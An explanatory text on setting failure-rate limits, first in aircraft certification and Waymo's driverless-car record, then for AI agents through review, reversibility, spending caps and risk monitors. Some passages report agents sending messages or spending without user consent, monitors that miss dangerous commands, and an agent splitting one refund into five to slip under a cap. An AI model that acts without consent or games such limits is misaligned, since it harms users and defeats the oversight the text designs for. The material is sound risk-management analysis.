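The insurance broker in an earlier section could tolerate some wrong call summaries but had every policy change checked. Aviation regulators apply the same judgment through numerical limits. The worse the result of a failure, the rarer it must be. Their strictest limit is so low that no manufacturer could test an aircraft long enough to prove it complies. Proving a failure rate is easier for driverless cars, because people crash cars far more often than airliners crash, and one company's cars have now driven enough miles to answer part of the question of how safe they are.

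### Severity classes

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets limits on how often the systems of a large aircraft may fail. The limits apply to each "failure condition", a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as a loss of all braking, regardless of which parts caused it.

| Class | Effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margins, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
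| Major | Significantly lower safety margins, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Failures with no effect on safety have no rate limit, and manufacturers don't have to prove that they meet the limit for minor failures. The other limits are approximate because data on how often components fail are seldom precise.

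Other industries use similar scales. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four "safety integrity levels". For a system that works continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They decided that a new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. Adding up the risk of every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each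 an equal share of the total, or one failure per billion flight hours.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives another derivation, based on the size of the fleet. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each has ten critical systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways. If the whole fleet may have about one such accident in its lifetime, then

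permitted rate = accidents tolerated ÷ (fleet hours × failure conditions)

which is 1 ÷ (10 million × 100), or one in a billion.

The formula shows that a rate acceptable for a small fleet may be too high for a large one. Rushby notes that manufacturers now build thousands of aircraft of a single type. If 5,000 aircraft each flew the same hours and only just met the limit for all 100 conditions, they would have about 50 accidents instead of one. The FAA has still kept the figure because aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe in service. It doesn't treat the figure as a target for the accident rate.

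### Why testing can't prove it

By the rule of three, it takes about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to fly that long. Level 4 of IEC 61508 allows a failure rate ten times higher, but showing that a system meets it would still take 300 million hours.

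Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), made this argument about aircraft control software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

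Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement does not avoid impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but by then faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

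Testing is more practical for programs that receive fewer inputs. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second. If a program received only one input a day and engineers could test it at ten a second, they would need about 1.3 years to reach the same target. But they would also have to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

### What engineers rely on instead

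Engineers can reach very low failure rates by combining parts that each fail often enough to measure. Suppose an aircraft's main control system fails once per million hours and its backup once per 100,000 hours. Nobody notices a broken backup until the main system fails too. The FAA calls this a latent failure, which is much like a silent error.

The regulator wants manufacturers to eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical. Where they can't, one accepted method is to limit how long a failure can go unnoticed, so that this time multiplied by the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The backup therefore needs testing at least every 100 hours. It is then broken at most about a thousandth of the time, and both systems should be down together no more than about once in a billion hours.

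Besides having a low calculated failure rate, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. Designers are expected to combine several protections, such as backups, physical separation between systems, failure warnings, and limits on the damage a failure can do. They also use fault tree analysis, which traces each possible catastrophe back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

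Pilots are part of this protection, but the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate how likely they are to make a mistake. Manufacturers instead have to show that the crew will recognise a warning and has a reasonable chance of responding correctly in time. If manufacturers can't show this, they must change the task or the system. This is stricter than requiring a doctor to sign an AI-drafted note and assuming that the doctor will find the errors.

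For complex software, where exhaustive testing is impossible, regulators look at how carefully the developers worked. The guidelines Rushby describes, which were in use when he wrote, set 66 objectives for reviews, tests and documents if a failure could be catastrophic, and 28 if its effects would be minor. He points out that meeting more objectives provides more evidence that a program is correct, but does not show that its failure rate is below one in a billion rather than one in a million.

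One answer is that careful work makes it more likely that a program has no dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. The regulator also needs only enough confidence at first to cover the first few months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those aircraft fly without failures, their hours then support a larger fleet.

According to Rushby, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. He credits the guidelines, along with the industry's habit of investigating every accident, its slow pace of change and its safety culture. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software met its specification, so checking the code against that specification would not have prevented the crashes.

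### Failures that are not independent

The calculation for the main system and its backup assumed that they fail independently. Suppose that 1% of the faults that disable the main system also disable the backup, perhaps because the two systems share a power supply. Both then fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times the permitted rate. The FAA therefore counts a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It lists fire, leaking fluids, shared sensors, and mistakes in design or maintenance among the possible common causes.

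Engineers can separate two pieces of hardware, but making sure that two programs don't contain the same mistake is much harder. They can have three teams write the same program and let the majority decide. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong at the same time is about 3 in a trillion per run, or about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability per hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

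John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later experiments found the same. Programmers working separately can still find the same part of a problem difficult. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, human testers and an automated check also tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

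Testing can't rule out rare shared failures either. Suppose two versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of finding no shared failure. So although experiments can show that two versions aren't independent, they can't show that the versions are independent enough for an aircraft.

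### How many miles a driverless car needs

People driving cars in the US have fatal accidents often enough to make a statistical test conceivable. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher:

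3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Driverless cars that are safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If their true death rate were half the human rate, they would have a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be about 74%.

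Measuring the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than theirs, and about 125 million miles would be enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. Injury data can therefore give an answer long before data on deaths can, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of events.

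Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need more than test-driving to prove their cars safe before releasing them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses simulations, among other methods. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can cover rare dangers cheaply, but their accuracy depends on how realistically the company models other road users.

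### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published figures, except for the expected number of deaths, which uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate.

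| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Deaths | About 3 | No separate figure | Unknown |

Chance can't explain the difference in injury crashes between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo had about 180 such crashes, so its true rate is probably within about 15% of the measured rate, which is far below the human one. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is also statistically significant, but three crashes are too few to show whether it is nearer 85% or 99%.

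Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because its total of just under 275 million miles is too small for a statistically significant result. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Waymo's method counts this crash even though the Waymo didn't cause it, because it includes crashes regardless of fault. The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it.

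### Testing the comparison

The human figures come mostly from police reports, which miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and show the same 82% reduction. They also help answer the objection that Waymo's cars have fewer injuries partly because they sometimes travel empty, since their airbags open whether or not anyone is on board.

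Waymo's comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. This is the right baseline for asking whether replacing today's average driver would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. An insurance claims study that Waymo describes doing with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. No one has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive.

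Location makes a larger difference. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the estimated human rate is much higher in San Francisco. The overall 82% reduction could therefore change if Waymo shifted driving from one city to another, even if its cars were just as safe in each city as before.

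Waymo publishes its data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals, but it has an obvious interest in the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The study supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash much less overall. Its figure doesn't contradict the 82%, because it covers earlier years and includes crashes without injuries.

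Software changes are harder to deal with because Waymo's total combines every version since it began driving without people at the wheel. Waymo's analysis of 170 million miles and its June 2026 analysis of 220 million both found an 82% reduction in injury crashes. This stability is reassuring, but a running total is slow to reflect recent changes. If the injury rate had doubled over the latest 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

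Looking at those 51 million miles separately would reveal such a change, because Waymo would have about 70 injury crashes instead of 34. This can't work for deaths, because at 51 million miles a quarter Waymo needs about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and it will probably have changed the software by then. Evidence about deaths must therefore combine several software versions or come from other methods.

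### The construction closure

The human figures also exclude freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison. The 82% therefore doesn't measure Waymo's safety on freeways, where it had problems in November 2026. Analysts have raised a related concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries,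 and paused freeway driving elsewhere.

Before the pause, Waymo had offered freeway service in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California for the second time that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

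None of these incidents would appear in a count of injury crashes. A car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone has still made a dangerous mistake, and the same mistake could injure someone next time. Waymo's cars also run similar software, so a weakness in one is probably present in many others, and failures across the fleet aren't independent either.

An average failure rate can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of road closure once every 100,000 miles and has an injury crash at one in every 20 of them. That adds 0.5 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's current 0.67, and the total is still 69% below the human rate. Aviation sets a limit for each failure condition, which would expose the problem because an injury crash at one in every 20 closures is unacceptable whatever the average.

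But a ban can also cause injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Waymo's record suggests that a ban on city streets would cause more injuries than it prevented. There is no published comparison that could settle the question for freeways, and Waymo can't collect the miles needed to make one while its cars are kept off them.

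## AI agents: how often each kind of action may fail

An AI agent in a firm's back office may file emails, issue refunds and delete old records, and a mistake does far more harm in some of these tasks than in others. Aviation regulators set stricter limits on how often a failure may happen when its effects are worse. A firm can likewise set a separate limit on the failure rate for each kind of action its agent takes.

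### The tolerable failure rate

Suppose an agent takes *N* actions of one kind each month. Each fails with probability *p*, and a failure that nobody catches costs *L*. On average, *Np* actions fail and cost the firm *NpL*. If the firm will accept average losses of at most *B* a month, then *NpL* can't exceed *B*, so

*p* ≤ *B* ÷ (*NL*)

The right-hand side is the tolerable failure rate. The table shows it for a limit of $10,000 a month.

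| Loss per undetected failure | Example | Limit at 1 million actions a month | Limit at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | An email in the wrong folder | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $500 | A refund to the wrong customer | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| $1 million | Deletion of a live database | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

At the lower volume, an agent that gets 99% of its actions right is good enough to file emails, but it would lose the firm an average of $5 million a month if it issued refunds. Each row assumes that one job uses the whole $10,000. A firm whose agent does all three jobs has to split that amount among them, so every limit becomes stricter.

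### Checks, reversals and volume

A check relaxes the limit if it happens before the action takes effect. If reviewers examine a share *v* of actions and catch a share *d* of the failures they see, the limit becomes

*p* ≤ *B* ÷ (*NL*(1 − *vd*))

For the $500 refunds, checking a random 10% with a catch rate of 40% raises the highest acceptable failure rate only from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 48,000. Checking every refund with the same catch rate raises it to 1 in 30,000. An automated check of every refund would raise it to 1 in 5,500 if it caught 89% of failures, the same share of planted commands that Anthropic's automated check caught.

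Reversing a mistake lowers *L* instead. If the firm can recover 90% of wrong refunds at a cost of $10 each, the average loss falls from $500 to $59, and the limit is 1 in 5,900. But the firm can only reverse mistakes it notices in time. If it notices half of them, the average loss is about $280 and the limit is 1 in 28,000.

If an agent takes ten times as many actions, the allowed failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was. Reviewers also check a smaller share of the actions unless the firm hires more of them. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) describes an invented refund system in which 1% of actions are unsafe and each one that gets through costs $200. Reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. The firm accepts losses of $300,000 a year.

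| Refunds a day | Unsafe refunds caught | Yearly loss without review | Yearly loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 85% | $219,000 | $33,000 |
| 1,644 | 31% | $1.2 million | $828,000 |

The volume rises about 5.5 times and the loss 25 times. At 300 refunds a day, the firm would stay within its limit even without review, so a successful pilot wouldn't show that the review was good enough for the full volume. Staying within the limit at full volume would take 1,451 reviews a day. If the firm kept to 600 reviews a day and made every refund wait for approval, the queue would grow by more than 1,000 refunds a day.

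Higher volume also exposes failures that small tests miss. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but would happen about ten times in a million actions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures by estimating how likely each test query was to cause one. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

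### Average harm and the chance of a catastrophe

The tolerable failure rate depends on how large a single loss could be, as well as on average harm. Ten thousand losses of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million both average $10,000, but only the second could bankrupt a firm with $500,000 in the bank. If the firm took that 1% risk every month for five years, it would have a 45% chance of going bankrupt.

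The firm can instead limit the chance of any catastrophe. If failures are independent, the same calculation as for the steps of a long task gives

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Failure rate per action | Chance of at least one in a million actions | Average loss at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | $10,000 |
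| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | $1,000 |

A firm that accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month needs a failure rate of one in a billion, ten times stricter than its limit on average harm requires. But a limit on the chance of catastrophe treats a $1 million loss the same as a $1 billion loss, and it doesn't work for small errors, some of which are bound to happen. So it makes sense to set both limits for actions that could ruin the firm.

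Insurers also have to allow for rare, very large losses. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose insurance premiums based on both the expected loss and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Using 1,000 real runs by coding agents, they estimate that stepping in before risky actions would cut the worst-case average by 72%. They calculate the losses from written rules because insurers don't yet have a history of settled claims for AI agents.

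### When one flaw affects many users

Agents that share a model don't fail independently, because an update can give every customer the same flaw on the same day. Suppose the $1 million failures come in batches of 1,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, the monthly chance of any catastrophe falls from 1% to 1 in 100,000, but each catastrophe costs $1 billion, so the average monthly loss is still $10,000. A limit on the chance of catastrophe would therefore make shared failures look safer than independent ones.

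Having more customers doesn't remove this risk. When losses are independent, the average loss per customer becomes more predictable as the number of customers grows, which is why insurance works. Xu and colleagues show that a shared failure limits how predictable it can get. Suppose an update has a probability *q* of raising the average loss per customer from *m* to *M*. However many customers there are, the standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below

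√(*q*(1 − *q*)) × (*M* − *m*)

If there is a 1% chance that the loss rises from $10 to $1,000, the minimum is about $99, five times the expected loss of $20. The developer can make a shared failure smaller by releasing each update to 1% of customers first, as long as someone checks those customers' results before everyone else gets the update.

### Putting a price on harm

*L* depends on the customer as well as the action, because the same wrong action can be harmless in a test system and disastrous at a bank. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, charging every customer the same premium overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000.

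Other harms have no obvious price, such as when an assistant reveals the diagnosis of a user's relative to a group of friends. The relative may never have agreed to deal with an AI agent, and a firm that counts only its own costs will ignore the harm to them. If the firm's estimate of *L* is ten times too low, it will allow ten times too many failures, so it should use a pessimistic estimate when it is unsure.

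### Measuring an agent's reliability

A firm also needs to know how often its agent fails, but most benchmarks report only the share of tasks completed. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sets a target of about 1 in 100,000 for the chance that an agent damages an existing service, and reports that no current system is close to meeting it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

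| Dimension | Question | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed |
| Robustness | Does it cope with technical faults, new data formats and rephrased instructions? | Accuracy with the disturbance divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Average squared gap between confidence and result |
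| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − (violation rate × average severity) |

An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36 for consistency, while one that always fails scores the maximum of 1. The metrics therefore measure something different from accuracy.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent could behave well 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe the other 1%, and still have a good average. The safety score partly shares this weakness. An agent that commits the most severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the mildest in 4%. The most severe violations count only four times as much as the mildest, whereas the losses in the first table differ by a factor of a million. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026)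 recommends keeping all metrics separate and setting minimum results before testing begins.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, while reliability improved only slightly. The models' stated confidence came to match their actual success rates more closely, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing the tasks they would fail from those they would complete. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

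Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the results from the final version of the paper. For that version, the researchers corrected the consistency formula, which had given zero to any task with mixed results, and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers online. Among the newer models they added, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't yet cover the latest models.

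"Slightly" depends on the scale, though. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, so even a poor agent has a fairly high reliability score. The most reliable agent is 70% closer to perfect accuracy than the agent at the bottom of the table, and 58% closer to perfect reliability. Reliability still lags accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw scores.

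These tests are also too small to establish a very low failure rate. If an agent made no mistakes in five attempts at each of 26 tasks, and all 130 attempts were independent, the rule of three would only show that its failure rate was below about 2.3%.

### Matching scrutiny to consequences

A firm that can't examine every action needs a rule for choosing which ones to examine. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that sits between an agent and its tools and decides how much scrutiny each action needs. If a request is ambiguous, the software asks the user what they meant. If the agent's information is out of date, it has the agent look again. Otherwise it estimates the probability that the action will fail, rates how bad a failure would be from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two to get the expected harm.

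The software can let the agent act, verify the action, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask a person for approval, or abstain. For each available response, it adds the cost to the expected harm that would remain, then picks the response with the lowest total. A sandbox is available mainly for reversible changes, and approval for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

The next table applies the paper's standard costs to three invented actions, each with a 20% chance of failing.

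| Action | Consequence if wrong | Act at once | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Not available | Not available |
| Reversible edit | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Not available |
| Irreversible payment | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Not available | 0.06 |

CASEL would run the search, try the edit in a sandbox and ask a person to approve the payment. A rule based only on uncertainty would treat all three alike.

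Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation with tasks of 20 actions each. Every rule had the same computing budget, apart from the run with no safeguards.

| Actions that get the most scrutiny | Tasks with a seriously harmful failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0% |
| Those most likely to fail | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Those with the worst consequences | 4.4% | 13.8% |
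| Those with the highest expected harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL's choice | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL's choice, with verification only | 15.5% | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from considering consequences and having responses stronger than verification. CASEL's cost calculation reduces serious failures no more than ranking actions by expected harm does, but it needs about 30% fewer approvals. In a separate test, a tenth of the actions lacked information that only the user had. Asking the user cut the share of tasks with a serious failure from 18.5% to 8.4%. The simulation never used the option to abstain.

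Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each task a fixed budget of expected harm. The rate of serious failures rose from 7.0% to 11.8% because early actions used up the budget and the software then directed its effort at low-risk actions near the end.

CASEL depends heavily on good estimates. Serious failures rose from 7.0% of tasks to 16.6% when the software underestimated every failure probability by half, to 18.8% when it underestimated every consequence by half, and to 21.0% when every response was half as effective as it assumed. It still did better than the rule based on uncertainty, but a firm can't count on a rate of 7.0%.

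The simulation's assumption that approval prevents 96% of failures is especially doubtful, because testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approval prevented only 13.6% of failures, the total for sending the payment to a person for approval would be 0.21, which is worse than acting at once, and verification would become the best choice.

### A test of personal assistants

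*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants take actions their users haven't agreed to. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants tested. They built a simulated world of businesses and people and set traps in it. In one, the user wonders what a friend would think of a draft but hasn't approved sending it, so the assistant should ask before sending it. Every trap had a matching control in which acting was right, so an assistant couldn't look safe by refusing everything.

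| Assistant | Errands completed | Traps without a violation | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash with basic instructions | 50% | 59% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with basic instructions | 51% | 72% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with basic instructions | 64% | 75% | 94% |
| OpenClaw, an open-source assistant | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |

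Much of Fo's lead came from the instructions and other software around the model. The guardrails added only about six percentage points on the traps, which could be due to chance. They hardly improved the assistant's decisions, but fewer of its mistakes took effect. It still tried to send much the same unwanted emails, and the software held them until the user replied. But users had to answer more questions, an average of 0.82 per trap compared with 0.23 to 0.50 for the models with basic instructions.

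The percentages don't show how often violations happen in real use, because every trap was designed to cause one. Some counts are also small. Fo never overspent in nine attempts, but its true rate of overspending on such traps could still be as high as 28%. Olieslagers and colleagues read the ten violations that the automated graders recorded for Fo and concluded that none was a clear harm. However, they work for Wajo, which makes Fo, and they haven't measured how well the graders agree with people.

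### Assessing a change to an agent

A measured failure rate may no longer apply after the firm changes the agent. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, describe how to use past records to estimate the effect of a change before it goes live. Suppose that a monitor scores the risk of each command, and the firm wants to start blocking commands with high scores. It can apply the new rule to its logs, with one of three results for each run:

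- If the rule blocks nothing, the recorded outcome still holds.
- If the rule ends the run, the firm counts any harm that had already happened, plus whatever cost it has decided to assign to a stopped run.
- If the rule blocks a command but lets the agent try something else, the log can't show what would happen next. The firm has to restore a saved copy of the system from that moment and run the agent again, or settle for a range.

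Zhao and colleagues tested two rules of the last kind on 7,200 logged runs in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking a security policy.

| Rule | Harm rate from the log alone | With reruns | In live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (blocks something in 14% of runs) | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Strict (blocks something in 41% of runs) | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

They had decided to approve a rule only if they could show that the harm rate was at most 25% and the success rate at least 37%. They couldn't decide either case from the log alone. With the reruns, they rejected the lenient rule and approved the strict one, and live tests led to the same decisions. The reruns needed about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to support a decision. A 25% limit is fine for trying out the method, but far too high for an agent that handles customers' money.

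The log has to record when each harm happened. With those times, Zhao and colleagues could show that a rule that ends runs kept harm below 6.4%, but without them they could show only that it stayed below 15.9%. The logs didn't help them assess a new model, which reproduced none of the 99 logged runs they tried, so a firm that switches models needs new tests.

Testing agents separately can also be misleading. When two agents worked one after the other in the same workspace, both broke the policy four times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

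### When sampling can't show that the limit is met

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below *B*/(*NL*) takes 3*NL*/*B* checks without an error. The agent takes *N* actions a month, so even if someone checks all of them, this takes

3*L* ÷ *B* months

The time needed to collect enough actions to test a limit doesn't depend on volume, because a busier agent has a stricter limit but also provides more actions to check. With *B* at $10,000 and a million actions a month, testing the email limit takes only 300 checks. Testing the refund limit takes 150,000 checks, or 12,500 hours at five minutes each. Testing the database limit would take 25 years of perfect checks on every action, and the firm would have changed the model long before then.

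At that point the firm has to change what the agent can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats expected harm as the product of the failure probability, the exposure, the agent's authority, and the number of later steps a failure affects before someone catches it. Narrowing the agent's authority therefore reduces expected harm even if the model doesn't improve.

The firm can make the action reversible, for example by having the agent archive databases for 30 days instead of deleting them. If restoring one costs $1,000, the limit rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. This works well for a missing database, which people will notice, but less well for a wrong figure in a ledger. The firm also has to test that it can restore the data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes recoverability among the things to measure in systems that act on the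 outside world.

The firm can also cap the size of each action. If a payment could otherwise lose $1 million, a cap of $500 raises the allowed failure rate from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 50,000. The cap has to apply to the total of related actions. Otherwise, an agent could get around it by splitting one refund into five, an example from *Insuring Every Action* (2026). A daily cap on total spending by all copies of the agent also limits how much the firm can lose in a day if a shared flaw makes every copy fail at once.

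Requiring approval makes sense when there are few enough actions for someone to examine each one properly. People who approve a stream of routine requests catch few of the dangerous ones, so the firm should plant errors to measure the catch rate. Srivastava would count only the lowest catch rate statistically compatible with the test result. If reviewers catch 17 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 85%, but the firm would count only about 66%.

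If none of these measures is enough, the firm should leave the action to people. It may lose little by doing so, because the most dangerous actions are often rare. Suppose an agent would save an hour's work a month, worth $60, by deleting ten databases, and each wrong deletion would cost $1 million. The agent saves $6 per deletion, so it is worth using only if it deletes the wrong database less than about once in 170,000 deletions.
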